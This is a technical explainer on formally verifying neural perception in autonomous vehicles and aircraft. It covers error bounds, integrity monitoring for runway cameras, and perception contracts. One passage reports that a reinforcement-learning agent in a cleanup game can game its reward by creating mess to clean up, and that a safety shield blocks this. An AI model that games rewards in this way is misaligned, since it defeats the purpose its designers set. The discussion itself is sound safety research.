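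Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, which is a more likely mistake and would also take the car off the road. The proof also assumes that the characteriser classifies every image correctly. If the characteriser misses a right bend in a fraction γ of all images, the proof doesn't cover those images, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

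For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Audi network discards information not needed for its output, so nothing about the next lane is left in the last layers. A network that overlooks pedestrians would probably discard information about them in the same way, so a characteriser for "there is a pedestrian" would fail on the network that most needs checking.

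The characteriser could instead be a separate network that reads the image itself. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, allows several networks in one query. An engineer can now write "whenever network A detects a pedestrian, network B must detect one too". A proof would rule out cases where only B misses a pedestrian, but not cases where both networks do.

### Properties in words

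Vision-language models promise to save engineers the work of training a characteriser for every condition. These models learn from images with captions, and CLIP, a well-known example, turns both images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when image and text match. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to give meaning to a specification language. One of their specifications is

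predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

which requires that whenever the network answers "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in the image than "ears". The strength of a concept is the similarity between the image's numbers and those of several captions that mention the concept. To keep verification manageable, Mangal and colleagues don't run CLIP's image part in the proof. They fit a simple linear map (with a constant offset) from the analysed network's internal values to CLIP's and measure the similarity there.

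The rule about trucks can reveal that a network gives the right answer for the wrong reason. It applies only when the network answers "truck", so a network that never gives that answer satisfies it. The language also allows rules in the other direction, for example that an image with metal and wheels but no ears must lead to "truck" or "car". A similar rule for pedestrians would address missed detections, but it would depend on how CLIP represents a person and how well the linear map relates the analysed network's internal values to that representation. If those values contain no information about the pedestrian, no map from them can recover it.

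More recent work mostly uses these models to find errors, not to prove that there are none. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, compared the pattern of concepts in a new image with patterns from earlier correct and incorrect answers, and detected errors with about 80% accuracy. This would not be enough for a car. If the figure applied equally to right and wrong answers, and 10 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the monitor would catch 8 of the 10 errors and raise 198 false alarms. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes a wider set of such tools for testing, explaining and monitoring perception networks. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), a vision-language model labels parts of a robot's surroundings so that rules written in ordinary language can apply to them.

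In all of these, the vision-language model supplies the meaning of words such as "wheels" or "person", and it can be wrong. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) studies the mistakes such models make about what an image contains and how its parts belong together. The models are still valuable as a second check, especially because an engineer can add a new concept by writing a few captions.

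### Consistency over time and space

A program can sometimes detect a wrong label by comparing successive images, even when no single image reveals the error. If an object is labeled a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next, at least one of the labels is probably wrong, even if the program can't tell which. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) describes two formal languages for such checks. Timed quality temporal logic can refer to the objects in each frame, their labels and the time. Spatio-temporal perception logic adds positions and areas, so it can also require a car's bounding box to overlap with its own box in the following frames, or every three-dimensional box to contain at least one point measured by lidar, a laser scanner.

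One of their example requirements is that the software labels a new object within one second and doesn't change the label afterwards. The Tempe crash was part of their motivation. Uber's software broke this rule 4.2 seconds before the impact, when it changed the woman's label from "other" to "vehicle". The car still had enough room to stop, and a monitor could have raised the alarm at that moment, provided the software still treated her as the same object after each change of label. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a tool for checking such rules while the system runs.

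It is harder to say whether the car should brake at such an alarm, because ordinary recordings break the rule too. In one sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, a detector labels a person as a cyclist in two frames and as a pedestrian in the next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule where necessary, for instance by requiring the correct label in only four frames out of five. They also used their logic to find inconsistent labels in public data sets.

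These logics catch labels that flicker and boxes that jump. They don't catch a pedestrian whom the network misses in every frame, because their rules apply only to detected objects. The lidar rule has the same limit, since it requires laser points only for boxes the network has drawn. The reverse rule would require a box around every group of laser points that rises from the road in the car's path. It could expose a missed pedestrian without a formal definition of a pedestrian, as long as the laser scanner detects her.

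## How does assuming a bound on perception error restore the proof?

The braking proof fails if the distance estimate is too long when the controller decides not to brake. An engineer can repair it without defining what an obstacle looks like, by assuming that the estimate is never wrong by more than a fixed amount, called an error bound. The controller then brakes earlier by that amount. Control theorists have extended this idea to machines much more complicated than the car, but their proofs still depend on the bound being correct. Long records of past faults support such bounds for satellite landing guidance, but nobody has comparable records for a camera network.

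### The braking car with an error of up to 2 m

Suppose the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 m. At 15 m/s the car needs 21.75 m, so the controller now lets it hold its speed only if the *estimated* distance is more than 23.75 m. The true distance is then more than 21.75 m, and the rest of the proof works as before. For any error bound ε, the car may hold its speed if

estimated distance > v²/(2B) + 0.2v + ε

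Allowing for perception error makes the car more cautious than necessary. If the estimate is 2 m too short, the car may start braking 25.75 m from the obstacle and stop 7 m before it. With perfect perception, it would stop at most 3 m before the obstacle. The proof would still hold if the estimates were much too short, but the car would be unpleasant to ride in.

Speed errors require a separate allowance. If the speed reading can be 0.5 m/s too low, the controller has to plan for 15.5 m/s when the reading is 15 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so this adds another 1.4 m.

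A single bound also has to cover the worst conditions in which the car will drive. If the network's errors reach 10 m at night but only 1 m during the day, the car must allow for 10 m of error at noon too. Mitra and colleagues consider a uniform bound workable where the surroundings hardly change but too restrictive where they vary more. This is one reason for perception contracts, whose bounds can vary with the state.

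### A missed detection has no size

An error bound limits the difference between an estimate and the true value. If the network doesn't report a pedestrian, there is no estimate to compare with the true distance. The controller then behaves as if the road were clear, which amounts to estimating an infinite distance, so no finite bound ε holds for the error.

At 15 m/s and 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.75 m closer to the pedestrian in each frame in which the network misses her. Suppose she comes into view 60 m ahead. The car travels 36.25 m, or about 48 frames, before it reaches the 23.75 m threshold, so a network that misses her in only the first 20 frames does no harm. If it misses her in the first 60, she is only 15 m away when it detects her, and the car hits her at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) even with immediate full braking.

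The proof would also work if the network never missed the same person in more than 48 successive frames, but this assumption is harder to check than a bound on distance errors. An engineer can measure distance errors by comparing each of the network's estimates with the true distance, whereas counting misses requires finding the people the network didn't detect and deciding who counts as a pedestrian. Misses in successive frames also tend to have the same cause, since a person in dark clothes against a dark hedge looks much the same a twentieth of a second later.

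### Staying close to the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derive an error bound from the data on which the perception module learned. They consider a vehicle whose motion follows known linear equations, and a learned program that reads its position from camera images. Their main assumption is that the error changes gradually as the vehicle moves. If x_d is a state in which the camera took a training image, then for every state x within a radius r of it

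error at x ≤ error at x_d + S · |x − x_d|

The slope S is the most the error can grow per metre. If the error at the training point is 0.1 m and S is 0.2, the error one metre away is at most 0.3 m.

This bound is useful only while the vehicle stays near states covered by the training data. Perception errors affect whether it stays there, because a wrong position estimate steers the vehicle off course. Two inequalities describe this circular dependence. E is the largest perception error during the run, and R is the largest error at any training point. D is how far the vehicle would stray from the training data with perfect perception, and g is the controller's sensitivity, or how many metres the vehicle goes off course per metre of perception error.

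distance from training data ≤ D + g·E
E ≤ R + S · (distance from training data)

Putting the first into the second gives

E ≤ (R + S·D) / (1 − S·g)

as long as S·g is less than 1 and the vehicle stays within the radius r. (The published theorem has D in place of S·D, but the two inequalities lead to S·D.) With R = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, D = 0.5 m and g = 2, the error never exceeds 0.33 m and the vehicle stays within 1.17 m of the training data. With g = 5, S·g equals 1. An error can then push the vehicle far enough away to cause an equally large new error, and the bound disappears.

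Dean, Matni and colleagues therefore design the controller to keep g within the limit. This makes the controller less responsive, but they prove that for some systems, a controller that exceeds the limit can become unstable.

Two simulations tested the method. In one, the images were 64 by 64 pixels and showed a blurry white circle on a black background. In the other, a car followed a fixed route in the driving simulator CARLA, with dashboard images of 800 by 600 pixels. Two perception methods estimated the car's position. One was a small neural network that needed about 30,000 training images from around the route. The other compared each new image with about 200 reference images from known positions. Over 200 runs, the controllers with limited sensitivity stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed and caused control to fail.

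To estimate the slope S, the researchers took many extra samples around each training point and used the steepest slope they found. A steeper slope could lie between the samples, so the theory adds a safety margin, but calculating this margin requires a second smoothness constant, which they assume. The number of samples also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten samples per dimension means 100 for a position on a flat surface and a million for the six numbers that describe an aircraft's position and orientation.

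The theory also treats the image as a fixed function of the state, ignoring weather and light, though the paper suggests that the results extend to disturbances with a limited effect on the estimate. Missed detections violate the smoothness assumption. If a network reports a pedestrian at 30 m and misses her at 29.9 m, its error jumps, so the error's slope has no finite bound.

### A stricter condition for barrier functions

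Dean, Taylor and colleagues showed how to build an error bound into a control barrier function, here written m(x) after the car's margin. Its rate of change has two parts: a(x), the change that occurs without any action by the controller, and b(x)·u, the change that an action u adds. The ordinary safety condition is

a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ −α(m(x))

The function α, which is zero at zero and increases with m, sets how fast the margin may shrink. All the terms depend on the true state x, which the controller doesn't know. The measurement-robust condition uses the estimate x̂ instead and subtracts an allowance for its error:

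a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u − ε·(K_a + K_α + K_b·|u|) ≥ −α(m(x̂))

- ε is the error bound, the largest possible distance between x̂ and x.
- K_a is the fastest rate at which a changes with the state, so a(x) differs from a(x̂) by at most ε·K_a.
- K_α does the same for α(m), the permitted rate of shrinking.
- K_b does the same for b, the effect of the action. It is multiplied by |u|, the size of the action, because misjudging how the machine responds matters more when the action is strong.

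The subtracted term is the largest combined difference the error can cause. Any action that satisfies the new condition at the estimate therefore satisfies the ordinary one at the true state, and the original safety theorem applies. When ε = 0, the two conditions are the same.

For the braking car, the earlier rule let the margin m fall by at most m metres per second, so K_α is 1. If only the distance is uncertain, K_a and K_b are zero because a and b depend on speed alone. The correction then only subtracts 2 m from the estimated margin, which increases every distance threshold by 2 m. At 15 m/s, the car may hold its speed at an estimated 35.75 m, must brake with at least 3 m/s² at 28.25 m and must brake fully at 20.75 m.

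At estimates below 20.75 m, not even full braking satisfies the condition. The car should still brake fully, which keeps the true margin from shrinking. For other machines the right response may be less obvious, so the paper also derives how large an error each state can tolerate before the condition has no solution. In practice, as Dean, Taylor and colleagues note, engineers often let the filter violate the condition slightly at a high penalty. The filter then always finds an action, but without a strict guarantee.

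Their experiment used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its tilt within limits. In the first test, they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. In the second test, a learned program estimated position and tilt from a virtual camera with a fixed view and 15 frames a second. It was trained on 800 labelled images covering a grid of positions and tilts. They set ε to 0.2, and again only the robust filter kept the Segway safe.

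The largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem didn't cover the run. The Segway stayed safe because a worst-case condition usually leaves some margin. But the bound failed even in a simulation with one viewpoint, one light source and a dense grid of training images, where a bound should be easiest to get right. The constants K were also estimates, taken from the steepest slopes between neighbouring grid points.

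The paper offers a partial remedy, a formula for how much data a bound requires. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training states, so halving it takes four times as many. The paper uses this formula to decide where to collect more images. But it notes that machine learning theory mostly deals with average errors, whereas a safety proof needs a bound at every state.

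### Safe learning with an assumed detector

Hunt and colleagues apply an error bound to reinforcement learning from images. Before each action, an object detector extracts the positions of the dangerous objects from the image and passes them to a shield, which uses a formally verified rule to replace unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones. For the braking car, this rule adds ε to the threshold, as above.

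The safety theorem assumes that the detector locates every safety-relevant object to within ε. Training the detector required only one picture of each object and one of the background. Software pasted the objects into the background at random places and angles to produce as many training images as needed. The learning program received the whole image, so it could also learn about objects that matter only for the reward.

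The experiments compared the method with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without the safety check in four simple simulated environments. The table gives the median of at least four runs.

| Environment | Unsafe actions without the check | Unsafe actions with it | Final reward without the check | Final reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X symbols, avoid O symbols | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
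| Follow another vehicle at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up, where hitting an obstacle makes more mess to collect | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The check prevented every unsafe action and barely reduced the reward, which rose considerably in the vehicle-following task. In the last environment, the program can cheat by making a mess and earning points for cleaning it up, and the check prevented this as well.

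The results show that the verified rule works when the detector does. In such games, every hazard looks like the picture from which the detector learned, so the results provide little evidence of how often a detector would meet the assumption elsewhere. The paper never gives a numerical value for ε. The assumption also requires that the detector never miss an object, since it must locate *every* object to within ε. In the software, the detector lists an object only if its score at some location reaches 0.5, and the rule checks only listed objects, so it would allow the program to steer into a hazard that scored 0.49.

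Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, which seems fair for their four environments. On a street, however, accepting the assumption about the detector means assuming most of what a safety proof would have to show.

### How landing aids get their error bounds

Aircraft have long relied on position estimates that can be wrong. The instrument landing system guides them to the runway with radio signals from the ground, and satellite navigation can do the same with signals from orbit. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume I* (2018) contains the international standards for these radio aids. National rules also set requirements. For example, the Philippine civil aviation authority (CAAP, 2023) requires satellite signals together with a "fault-free" receiver to meet a table of performance limits.

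Aviation engineers use three quantities instead of assuming that the error always stays below a fixed number. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin et al., 2026) explains them. The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can safely tolerate. The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds this limit without a warning. The protection level is an error bound that the equipment calculates during the flight and that holds with the required probability even if a fault has gone unnoticed. If the alert limit is 30 m, for example, the crew may use the system while its protection level is 20 m. If the protection level rises to 50 m, the system counts as unavailable and the crew must rely on other instruments.

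The standard way to calculate a protection level in satellite navigation is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which relies on having more measurements than are needed to calculate a position. If three instruments measure the same height and show 300, 301 and 340 m, the third is probably faulty. Similarly, a satellite receiver calculates the position that best fits all its measured distances to the satellites. It then checks each distance against that position, and a large disagreement reveals a fault.

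Some faults shift the position while causing hardly any disagreement, so RAIM also calculates how bad an unnoticed fault could be:

protection level = (worst error per unit of disagreement) × (largest disagreement the test might miss) + allowance for ordinary noise

The calculation requires a list of possible faults and the probability of each, because the protection level would be infinite without any restriction on the faults. Bruvik and colleagues point out that historical monitoring data support these probabilities for satellites. Ordinary noise has known causes, such as heat in the electronics and reflected signals, and typical faults include jumps in a satellite's clock.

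A camera network lacks this basis. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, compare perception with measurement in engineering, where the standard guide requires engineers to identify and assess every source of uncertainty. For a learned perception module they list seven:

- an unclear concept, such as "pedestrian"
- gaps in the situations used for training and testing
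- scenes that hide or blur the object
- the limits of the sensor
- labelling mistakes
- doubt about what the network has learned
- differences between training and actual operation

An engineer can study the sensor with ordinary physics, but no physical model predicts the errors that come from what the network has learned or from situations nobody has thought of.

CAAP, the Philippine aviation authority, can refer to a fault-free receiver in its rule because known equations determine position from the signals, so everyone can agree on what a correct receiver does. A runway network has no comparable definition of "fault-free".

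### Integrity checks for cameras that look for a runway

Even so, researchers have recently tried to develop the same kind of check for cameras, because cameras can provide position information without needing landing equipment on the ground or depending directly on satellites. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes how an aircraft could combine position estimates from a camera with those from its other sensors.

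Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate points such as the runway's corners in an image and to estimate the uncertainty of each location. A second program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these points. On unfamiliar images, the network may give a low uncertainty to a location that is badly wrong, so they added a check modelled on RAIM. The check uses the estimated position to calculate where the corners should appear, and rejects the result if the network's corners don't fit the known shape of the runway.

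This check detects many faults without defining what a runway looks like in pixels. But it can only detect corners that are inconsistent with each other. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners are consistent, and the check accepts a position that is wrong by the distance between the runways.

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for such a system. They simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, seen from 1 km away at a height of 150 m, with ordinary errors of about one pixel and an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000. With only the four corners, the protection level along the runway's direction was over 400 m. The corners provide eight measurements for six unknowns, which leaves little redundancy for checking the measurements against each other. The protection level fell to about 32 m with 20 points along the runway, and to below 26 m with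 30 points.

It also helps if other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation. From 2 km away, this reduced the four-corner level from over 700 m to below 140 m. Tilting the camera slightly changes the image in almost the same way as moving it forward, so the two are hard to distinguish from the image alone.

These levels depend on the assumed fault probabilities. Without real statistics, Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Two or more of the four corners would then be wrong about 6 times in 100 million, which is rare enough to ignore. But a network that mistakes some other line for the runway's edge misplaces two corners through a single error. If this happened once in 10,000 images, it would be ten times as frequent as the total integrity risk allows, and the method cannot monitor double faults with only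 four corners. Mistaking the parallel runway for the correct one is also a single error, but because it misplaces all four corners, the independence assumption gives it a probability of 1 in 10^16.

The paper says that operational use would require a limit on the real fault rate and a test of the network's stated uncertainties, and it describes a plan to use real runway images for this. Collecting such statistics will take more openness than is usual in the field. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a data set of runway images, notes that most systems so far rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and that their developers rarely describe the intended operating conditions in detail.

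Missed detections are easier to catch with a runway camera than with a pedestrian detector, because the crew knows there is a runway ahead. If the network finds none, the system counts as unavailable, and the aircraft uses its other instruments or breaks off the approach. A car cannot treat every image without a pedestrian as a fault, because roads usually have no pedestrians on them.

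## What is a perception contract, and how is one built and checked?

A uniform error bound demands the same accuracy in every state, which a controller rarely needs. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps its reading 5 mph below the limit will never speed. But in a car going 10 mph on a motorway, the speedometer could be off by 30 mph without danger of speeding. A perception contract instead sets a separate limit on the perception error for each true state, according to how much error the controller can tolerate there.

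With a contract, engineers can prove that the controller handles every error the contract permits. The safety argument still depends on how well they test the network, because they cannot prove that the network stays within the contract.

### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions, which for a system with an invariant come down to this:

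conformance: for every state x and all conditions e, h(x, e) is in M(x)
correctness: for every state x in the invariant and every estimate y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in the invariant

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in a state x inside the invariant. By conformance, the controller receives an estimate in M(x). By correctness, any such estimate leads to an action that keeps the machine inside the invariant. The same argument applies at every later step, so the machine never leaves the invariant.

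Enlarging M(x) makes it easier for the network to conform but harder for the controller to be safe with every estimate in the set. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, the network always conforms, but the controller cannot be safe with all of them. The controller is safe when M(x) contains only the true value, but no real network conforms to such a set.

The braking car shows what a useful contract looks like. Its controller allows for errors of 2 m, so at 15 m/s it brakes if the estimated distance is 23.75 m or less. Holding this speed for one more step is safe if the true distance is more than 21.75 m, and braking is safe if it is more than 18.75 m. The contract for this speed is therefore:

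- If the true distance is more than 21.75 m, any output is permitted, including no detection at all.
- If it is between 18.75 and 21.75 m, the estimate must be 23.75 m or less.

Shorter distances don't occur at this speed, because the invariant excludes them. The allowed error depends on the true distance, so no uniform bound can express it. At a true distance of 19 m, the estimate may be up to 4.75 m too long, but at 21.75 m it may be only 2 m too long. At 60 m, the network may miss the pedestrian altogether.

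A perception specification must define which outputs are acceptable and which images can show a given state. A contract defines only the acceptable outputs, which come from the safety requirement instead of a convention such as the 0.5 overlap threshold for object detectors. Mitra and colleagues point out that the tools for verifying networks therefore cannot check a contract. These tools relate a network's inputs to its outputs, whereas a contract relates the output to a ground truth that is not among the inputs.

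### Tolerance in mid-lane and at the edge

Lane keeping shows why the tolerable error depends on the state. Astorga and colleagues study a simulated electric vehicle that drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide and corrects its steering every 0.05 seconds, so it travels 14 cm between corrections. In the middle of the lane, with 2 m on either side, even a very wrong estimate cannot make it leave the lane before the next correction. When the vehicle is near the edge and pointing outwards, it must steer back at once, so the contract permits only estimates that make it do so.

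A badly chosen invariant can reverse this pattern. Suppose the invariant requires the vehicle to get closer to the centre line at every step. If the vehicle is 2 cm to the right of the line, a perception error of 3 cm can make it appear to be on the left, and the controller then steers the wrong way. The contract therefore requires the greatest accuracy where the vehicle is safest. Astorga and colleagues relaxed the invariant by combining the distance from the centre line and the heading error into one number, which was allowed to grow unless it was above 1. The vehicle still stays within about 1.2 m of the centre line, well inside the lane. They had divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions, and the change raised the number of regions where every training image was harmless from 22 to 30.

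One of their contracts applies when the vehicle is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and points slightly towards it. Let a be the error in the estimated position in metres, and b the error in the estimated heading in radians. Both are positive when the vehicle seems to be returning to the centre better than it is. If a + b is below 0.163, the contract only requires b to be below 0.132, or about 7.6 degrees. A second branch permits sums up to 0.415 under an extra condition. Neither branch limits negative errors, which make the vehicle steer back too hard. The braking car's contract is also one-sided and permits any estimate that is too short.

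### Learning a contract from images

Hsieh, Li and colleagues described a forerunner of these contracts in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into a grid. For each cell, they used images to fit a linear function that predicts the network's typical output from the true value. They then calculated the largest set of outputs around this prediction for which the controller is still safe.

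In parts of the grid, more than 90% of the network's real outputs fell inside the set, but near the centre of the lane many fell outside, for the reason just described. The sets also had simple shapes, so they could leave out harmless estimates. In 2023, Astorga and colleagues introduced a general theory under the name "perception contract" and a method that includes every harmless estimate in the training data.

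Their method starts with images from known positions. Each image yields a pair that consists of the true state and the network's estimate. A solver labels the pair "safe" if the controller, acting on this estimate, would stay within the invariant. Two programs then take turns:

1. A learner builds a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the true and estimated values, that accepts all the safe pairs and rejects all the unsafe ones found so far.
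2. A verifier searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would take the vehicle out of the invariant. It searches all possible pairs, not just those from images.
3. If the verifier finds such a pair, the learner adds it to the unsafe examples and builds a new tree. If it finds none, the tree is the contract.

The verifier, a commercial optimisation program called Gurobi, sometimes returned false counterexamples because it approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers. When it returned only false ones, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract. They acknowledge that such a contract is, strictly speaking, unproven.

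The experiments tested the method on the electric vehicle, using about 24,000 simulated images, and on a small robot that drives between rows of corn 76 cm apart, using about 7,700. The search found contracts for all 40 of the vehicle's regions at speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, and for all 25 of the robot's. When the contracts could refer only to the errors, and not to the true and estimated values separately, the search found contracts for 36 of the vehicle's regions and 18 of the robot's. This supports the idea that the tolerable error depends on the state.

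The vehicle can be unsafe even when every region has a contract. In 10 of the 40 regions, some of the training images were unsafe. The contracts there exclude these images, so the network is already known to violate those contracts. Astorga and colleagues report that when the vehicle is at the lane's edge, facing away from the lane, the network often fails and the controller drives off the road.

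The contracts were also tested on new images from 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In regions where all the training images were safe, the contract's classification of an estimate matched the estimate's actual effect on the invariant in 99.9% of cases. In the other regions, it matched in 80% to 89% of cases. These figures measure how well the contract separates harmless errors from harmful ones, not how often the network conforms to it, because correctly rejecting a bad estimate also counts as a match.

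Checking estimates against a contract can reveal errors that watching whether the vehicle stays in its lane would miss. In one image, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, so the controller kept the vehicle's heading when it should have steered right. This did no harm at low speed, but it would have broken the invariant at higher speed. The estimate violates the contract at any speed, so a low-speed test can expose the error.

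### Narrowing the conditions until the proof succeeds

For some combinations of network and weather, no contract can satisfy both conditions. Li and colleagues developed an algorithm that then excludes some of the weather from the guarantee instead of weakening the safety requirement. They applied it to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at an angle of 3 degrees. Like the camera-based landing systems described earlier, it calculates its position from runway points that a network finds in each image. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

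The algorithm starts with a wide range of two conditions, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun to the runway. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It samples states and conditions, runs the real perception software on the resulting images and fits a contract. For each state, M(x) is a ball around the typical estimate, large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples.
2. It calculates all the positions the aircraft could reach if perception returned any estimate in M(x).
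3. If these positions all lie within the boxes, the algorithm stops and reports the contract and the remaining conditions.
4. If at some moment they all lie outside, it reports a counterexample, meaning a set of starting positions and conditions from which the landing fails.
5. If they lie partly outside, it splits the starting positions into smaller sets, removes the conditions in which the estimates were worst and begins again.

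Li and colleagues prove that this process ends if the contracts converge to the network's real behaviour as the conditions narrow to a single normal case. They also applied the algorithm to a drone racing through gates in a simulated laboratory with varying fog and light. The table shows the results, including test runs in the conditions the algorithm kept and those it removed.

| Task | Rounds of narrowing | Samples inside the contract | Unsafe runs, kept conditions | Unsafe runs, removed conditions |
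|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 12 | 92.4% | 0 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Drone racing | 23 | 72.4% | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm removed most of the very dark and very bright conditions, as expected. It also removed conditions with normal ambient light and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees to the runway. Li and colleagues traced this to glare, which made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. In dimmer light, the same sun angle did not cause this problem because the sun made up for the darkness. A designer who tested light and sun angle separately could easily have missed this combination. When given a larger set of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 test runs from it were unsafe.

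The narrowed conditions are in effect an operational design domain derived from a proof. They are easier to check than "no heavy fog", since a light meter and a clock are enough to tell whether the aircraft is inside them. But they account only for the factors the engineers chose to vary, so the light and sun results can't be assumed to hold on a runway with fresh tyre marks or melting snow.

In one of the 30 safe landings, the aircraft left the region it was calculated to stay within, so the proof did not apply to that landing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the contract's incomplete conformance.

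*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from keeping a machine within limits to returning it to the right path. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the machine is from where it should be. If V keeps falling at some minimum rate, the machine must get there. A Lyapunov perception contract keeps the earlier conformance condition, but its correctness condition requires V to fall for every estimate in M(x), except in a small target region around the correct path.

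For the landing aircraft, the main part of V is half the squared position error. The target region is V ≤ 6.48, which corresponds to an error of 3.6 m, since 3.6²/2 = 6.48. A program divides the states into small cells and calculates an upper bound on V's rate of change in each. If V might not decrease in some cell outside the target region, the algorithm narrows the conditions and fits a new contract.

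Li and colleagues tested this on the same 2.3 km approach with two sets of images. One came from a simulator, with varying light and sun angle. The other came from Google Earth and showed Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow. The algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions for both sets. The Google Earth images are more realistic because they show real airports, clutter included. The flight itself was still simulated, at 10 m/s, much slower than an airliner lands.

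### Deriving the requirement without a network

The contracts described so far depend on data from a particular network, so engineers have to rebuild them after retraining it. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) build a contract without using data from a network. They start from the controller and the physics, let perception return anything, and calculate which outputs would lead to an accident. Ruling out those outputs gives the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the system safe. A network is safe in this system if and only if it satisfies that assumption.

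Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. They divided the position into left, middle and right, and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine combinations. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. A program works backward from the forbidden states, much as a shield's designer does, and marks the estimates that lead to them.

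Suppose the aircraft is on the right and points right. It must turn left immediately or it will leave the taxiway. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left:

- on the right, pointing right (the true state)
- on the right, pointing straight ahead
- in the middle, pointing right

In this state, the network must return one of these three outputs, two of which are wrong but harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using such relaxed requirements in training and testing, so that a network isn't penalised for errors that don't matter. Their industry partner already uses them to work out requirements for networks.

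This method complements the Illinois group's contracts because the weakest assumption describes what any network must achieve, and a fitted contract measures how close a particular network comes. Neither proves that the network meets the requirement, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible. Their division of the taxiway into three strips is coarse. They repeated the calculation with up to 101 strips, which took 82 seconds on a laptop, but a system with many more variables would be harder to analyze.

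### How many samples does conformance need?

Conformance must hold in every state and under all conditions, but engineers can only sample it. Both landing papers decide how many samples to take with the formula

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the number of samples needed to check a contract. If a contract contains a certain share of n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples, then with confidence 1 − δ, the true share is at most ε lower. For δ = ε = 0.01, n is 4.605 / 0.0002, or about 23,000. If the contract contains 99% of those samples, an engineer can be 99% confident that it contains at least 98% of all estimates from the same source. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed, but reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

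Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn. In both papers, the algorithm fits and scores the contract on the same samples. It makes the ball M(x) just large enough to contain the desired share of the samples, so the score is set in advance rather than measured. In an extreme case, a contract that permitted only the exact estimate seen in each sampled state would score 100%, but it might contain none of the network's next estimates.

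How much this matters depends on how freely the algorithm can adapt the contract to the samples. If the centres of the balls are fixed in advance and the algorithm chooses only one radius for all states, the formula still holds by a stronger theorem, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. If the algorithm picks the best of a million possible contracts, δ must be divided by a million, which raises n from 23,000 to about 92,000.

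When the contract is a neural network, the correction can be very large. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, prove an upper limit on the error rate of such a network. Because the limit starts from the network's score on its own training data, it adds a term of 12·s·√(k/n), where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of training samples, and s describes how sensitive the result is to the parameters. With s = 1, k = 1,000 and n = 23,000, the term equals 2.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take 1.44 billion samples. Worst-case theorems of this kind usually overstate the error rate, but they show that the simple formula omits a necessary correction for scoring the network on its own training data.

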